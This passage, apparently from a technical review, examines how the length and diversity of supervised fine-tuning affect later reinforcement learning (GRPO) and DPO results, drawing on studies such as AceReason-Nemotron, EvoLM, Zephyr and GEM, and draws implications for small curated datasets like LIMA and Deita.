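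Zhang and colleagues also report that Pass@128 did not predict which loss would be best. That would be a serious objection to Kang and colleagues' measure, but the numbers are doubtful. For ordinary SFT, Pass@128 is 20%, lower than the 27.5% for Pass@8. More attempts at the same puzzles can't lower the chance of solving them, so the two figures must come from different conditions or contain a lot of noise.

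### The case for a stronger start

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, reach the opposite practical conclusion, that stronger SFT models still lead to stronger final ones. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on up to 2.2 million worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems, then trained it with GRPO. In an earlier project, their group had applied the same GRPO recipe to a version of the same base model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on its own data.

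| Test | Stronger SFT model, before and after GRPO | DeepSeek's SFT model, before and after GRPO | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62.0 → 72.6 | 55.5 → 69.0 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 48.4 → 64.8 | 39.0 → 53.6 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 48.8 → 57.2 | 37.6 → 51.8 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 43.8 → 52.1 | 34.1 → 44.1 | 9.7 | 8.0 |

LiveCodeBench is a collection of recent programming problems. The stronger model finished ahead on all four tests, but its lead shrank on three of them, so the interaction was usually negative. In a closer comparison, between two of the group's own SFT models, the lead on AIME 2024 fell from 6.6 points to 1.6. Sampling alone gives a single score on that test a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the remaining lead could be close to zero. Olmo 3's DPO model kept most of its lead over the SFT model after RLVR.

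The findings probably disagree mostly because the SFT models were strengthened in different ways. Liu and colleagues' best SFT data had more problems and more solutions to each, so the model learns more and has more ways to succeed. Training repeatedly on a small dataset, or only on tokens the model already favours, can raise the SFT score while making the model's answers more alike.

Liu and colleagues' conclusion depends on choosing a suitable sampling temperature for GRPO. A higher temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often. One stage of GRPO raised their model's score on AIME 2024 from 62.0 to 67.6 at a temperature of 0.85, but only to 64.6 at 0.6 and 65.3 at 1.0. Kang and colleagues used 1.0 for every model. Some of their overtrained models might have done better at a higher temperature, so identical settings don't guarantee a fair comparison.

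### How many epochs are too many?

Aphale and Liu isolated the effect of repetition by varying only the length of SFT. They trained two code models on 5,000 programming problems with solutions, then ran the same GRPO training from several checkpoints. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| SFT epochs | Qwen 3B, Pass@1 after SFT | Qwen 3B, best Pass@10 during GRPO | DeepSeek 6.7B, Pass@1 after SFT | DeepSeek 6.7B, best Pass@10 during GRPO |
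|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 38.3% | 89.1% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 41.3% | 88.1% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 41.3% | 88.8% |

For Qwen, the order reversed completely. As SFT continued, the model's entropy fell, meaning it put more of its probability on a few next tokens. During GRPO, the Pass@1 of the most heavily trained Qwen model dropped to 2%, at which point 85% of groups would be wasted according to the formula. DeepSeek solved far more problems from the start, so it wasted few groups and extra epochs did no harm.

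The reversal for Qwen is smaller than it appears in the table. The 32-point gap is between the best scores that the models reached at any time during GRPO, on 40 problems. A fuller evaluation after GRPO, with 128 answers to each problem, gave 59.7% for the one-epoch model and 55.3% for the overtrained 5.8-epoch model, which did worst. The 1.9-epoch model did best, at 64.3%, but GRPO had lowered Pass@10 for every Qwen checkpoint.

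Pass@64 would not have identified the risky checkpoints here, since it stayed between 90% and 93% for all of them. One reason may be that the problems were too easy for this measure. A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Entropy was a better guide, but it can also mislead. When Aphale and Liu used a standard technique to spread the overtrained model's probabilities more evenly during SFT, its Pass@1 rose to 60% and its best Pass@10 during GRPO fell to 21%. Spreading probability over arbitrary tokens raises entropy without adding good alternative answers.

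Other studies disagree about how much fine-tuning is too much. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics examples for 1 to 32 epochs. Mathematics scores levelled off after about eight epochs, and scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked at two to four. Reinforcement learning added less as overtraining increased. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained models to navigate screens, the model with one epoch of SFT started with the lowest reward and finished with the highest. By contrast, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) continued SFT until the model had almost memorised its data and found no harm to later reinforcement learning; stopping too early was the greater risk.

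Part of the explanation may be that the number of epochs is a poor measure of how strongly SFT changes a model. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compared several 16-epoch schedules. Scores stayed stable or kept improving when the learning rate started moderately and decayed, but fell broadly when it was high and constant. Aphale and Liu used a constant rate, though a low one. The EvoLM models still gained less from reinforcement learning despite learning-rate decay, so decay does not fully prevent the problem.

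### What happens with DPO?

There is less direct evidence for DPO. *Zephyr* (2023) reports that its best chat model had one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO. After more than one epoch of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse. This overtraining occurred with 200,000 SFT examples, far more than most curated chat sets contain.

Ren's experiment of adding rejected answers to the SFT data, described earlier, produced a small but full reversal, in which the model that scored lower after SFT scored higher after DPO. This suggests that SFT can prepare a model for DPO in ways that the model's score after SFT doesn't measure.

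*From SFT to RL* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a more specialised task, detecting security vulnerabilities in code. More epochs of SFT consistently gave better models after DPO. The paper suggests that DPO needs a good SFT model to tell a vulnerable program from its corrected version, since the two may differ very little. If a task is still difficult for the model, further SFT can teach it something DPO needs, and this benefit may outweigh any loss of variety.

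Some SFT methods try to avoid the trade-off, such as the one in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which limits how far training moves the model. On Qwen3 4B, it preserved more of the model's general ability than ordinary SFT and provided a better starting point for DPO. *PriFT* (2026) tested another such method, DFT, which weights each token's loss by the probability the model already gives it. The DFT model was stronger than the ordinary SFT model but gained less from reinforcement learning.

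*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes GEM, a training method meant to preserve variety directly. The ordinary SFT loss keeps taking probability from every token except the one in the example, however likely that token already is. If the example is "I like coffee", training makes "tea" less likely, even though it would also be a sensible ending. In its simplest form, GEM takes probability only from the token the model currently rates most likely, and stops once that is the example's token.

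Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with GEM instead of the ordinary loss, which improved results from repeated sampling by 5 points on chat and 8 on code. GEM often needed only half as many samples to match the older methods. The experiment tested choosing among sampled answers, not DPO. GEM should matter most to developers who build preference pairs from their own model's output, because a wider range of answers gives them better answers to choose from and clearer contrasts to label.

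### What this means for curated sets

Small curated sets combine three risk factors: few examples, many epochs and a uniform style. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that, on relatively small datasets, the standard fine-tuning loss makes a model concentrate on the few answers it has seen. Curators often make this worse by keeping only one answer to each prompt, and LIMA's recipe trains on each answer up to 15 times.

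The smaller number of updates is a reason to be less concerned about LIMA. Its training repeated the data more than Aphale and Liu's did, but its final checkpoint had received at most about 310 updates, compared with roughly 1,800 for their most heavily trained models.

Deita is a closer match because its recipe uses 6,000 examples for six epochs, close to the 5,000 examples and 5.8 epochs that worked so badly for Qwen. Yet DPO improved Deita on both chat tests. The comparison is loose because Deita had a larger base model and a different task, but the result fits the difference between the two methods. DPO used preference pairs from a public set, which it could do even if Deita's own answers had become very similar.

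Uniform style is probably the least serious of the three, because the answers still vary in correctness, which RLVR needs. The greater danger is a selection rule that also removes variety in solution methods, as choosing the shortest solutions can. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) points out that earlier work on SFT data focused on the variety of problems and neglected the variety of solutions to each one.

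Developers who plan to use DPO can also test for a reversal directly, because DPO is much cheaper than GRPO. Each of Kang and colleagues' GRPO runs took up to five days on eight GPUs, so it made sense to look for a way to predict the result. At about $0.0003 per pair, the price reported earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO on 60,000 pairs costs around $18. Running it on copies of the SFT model saved after one, three and six epochs would cost less than $60 and would show which copy leads to the best final model.
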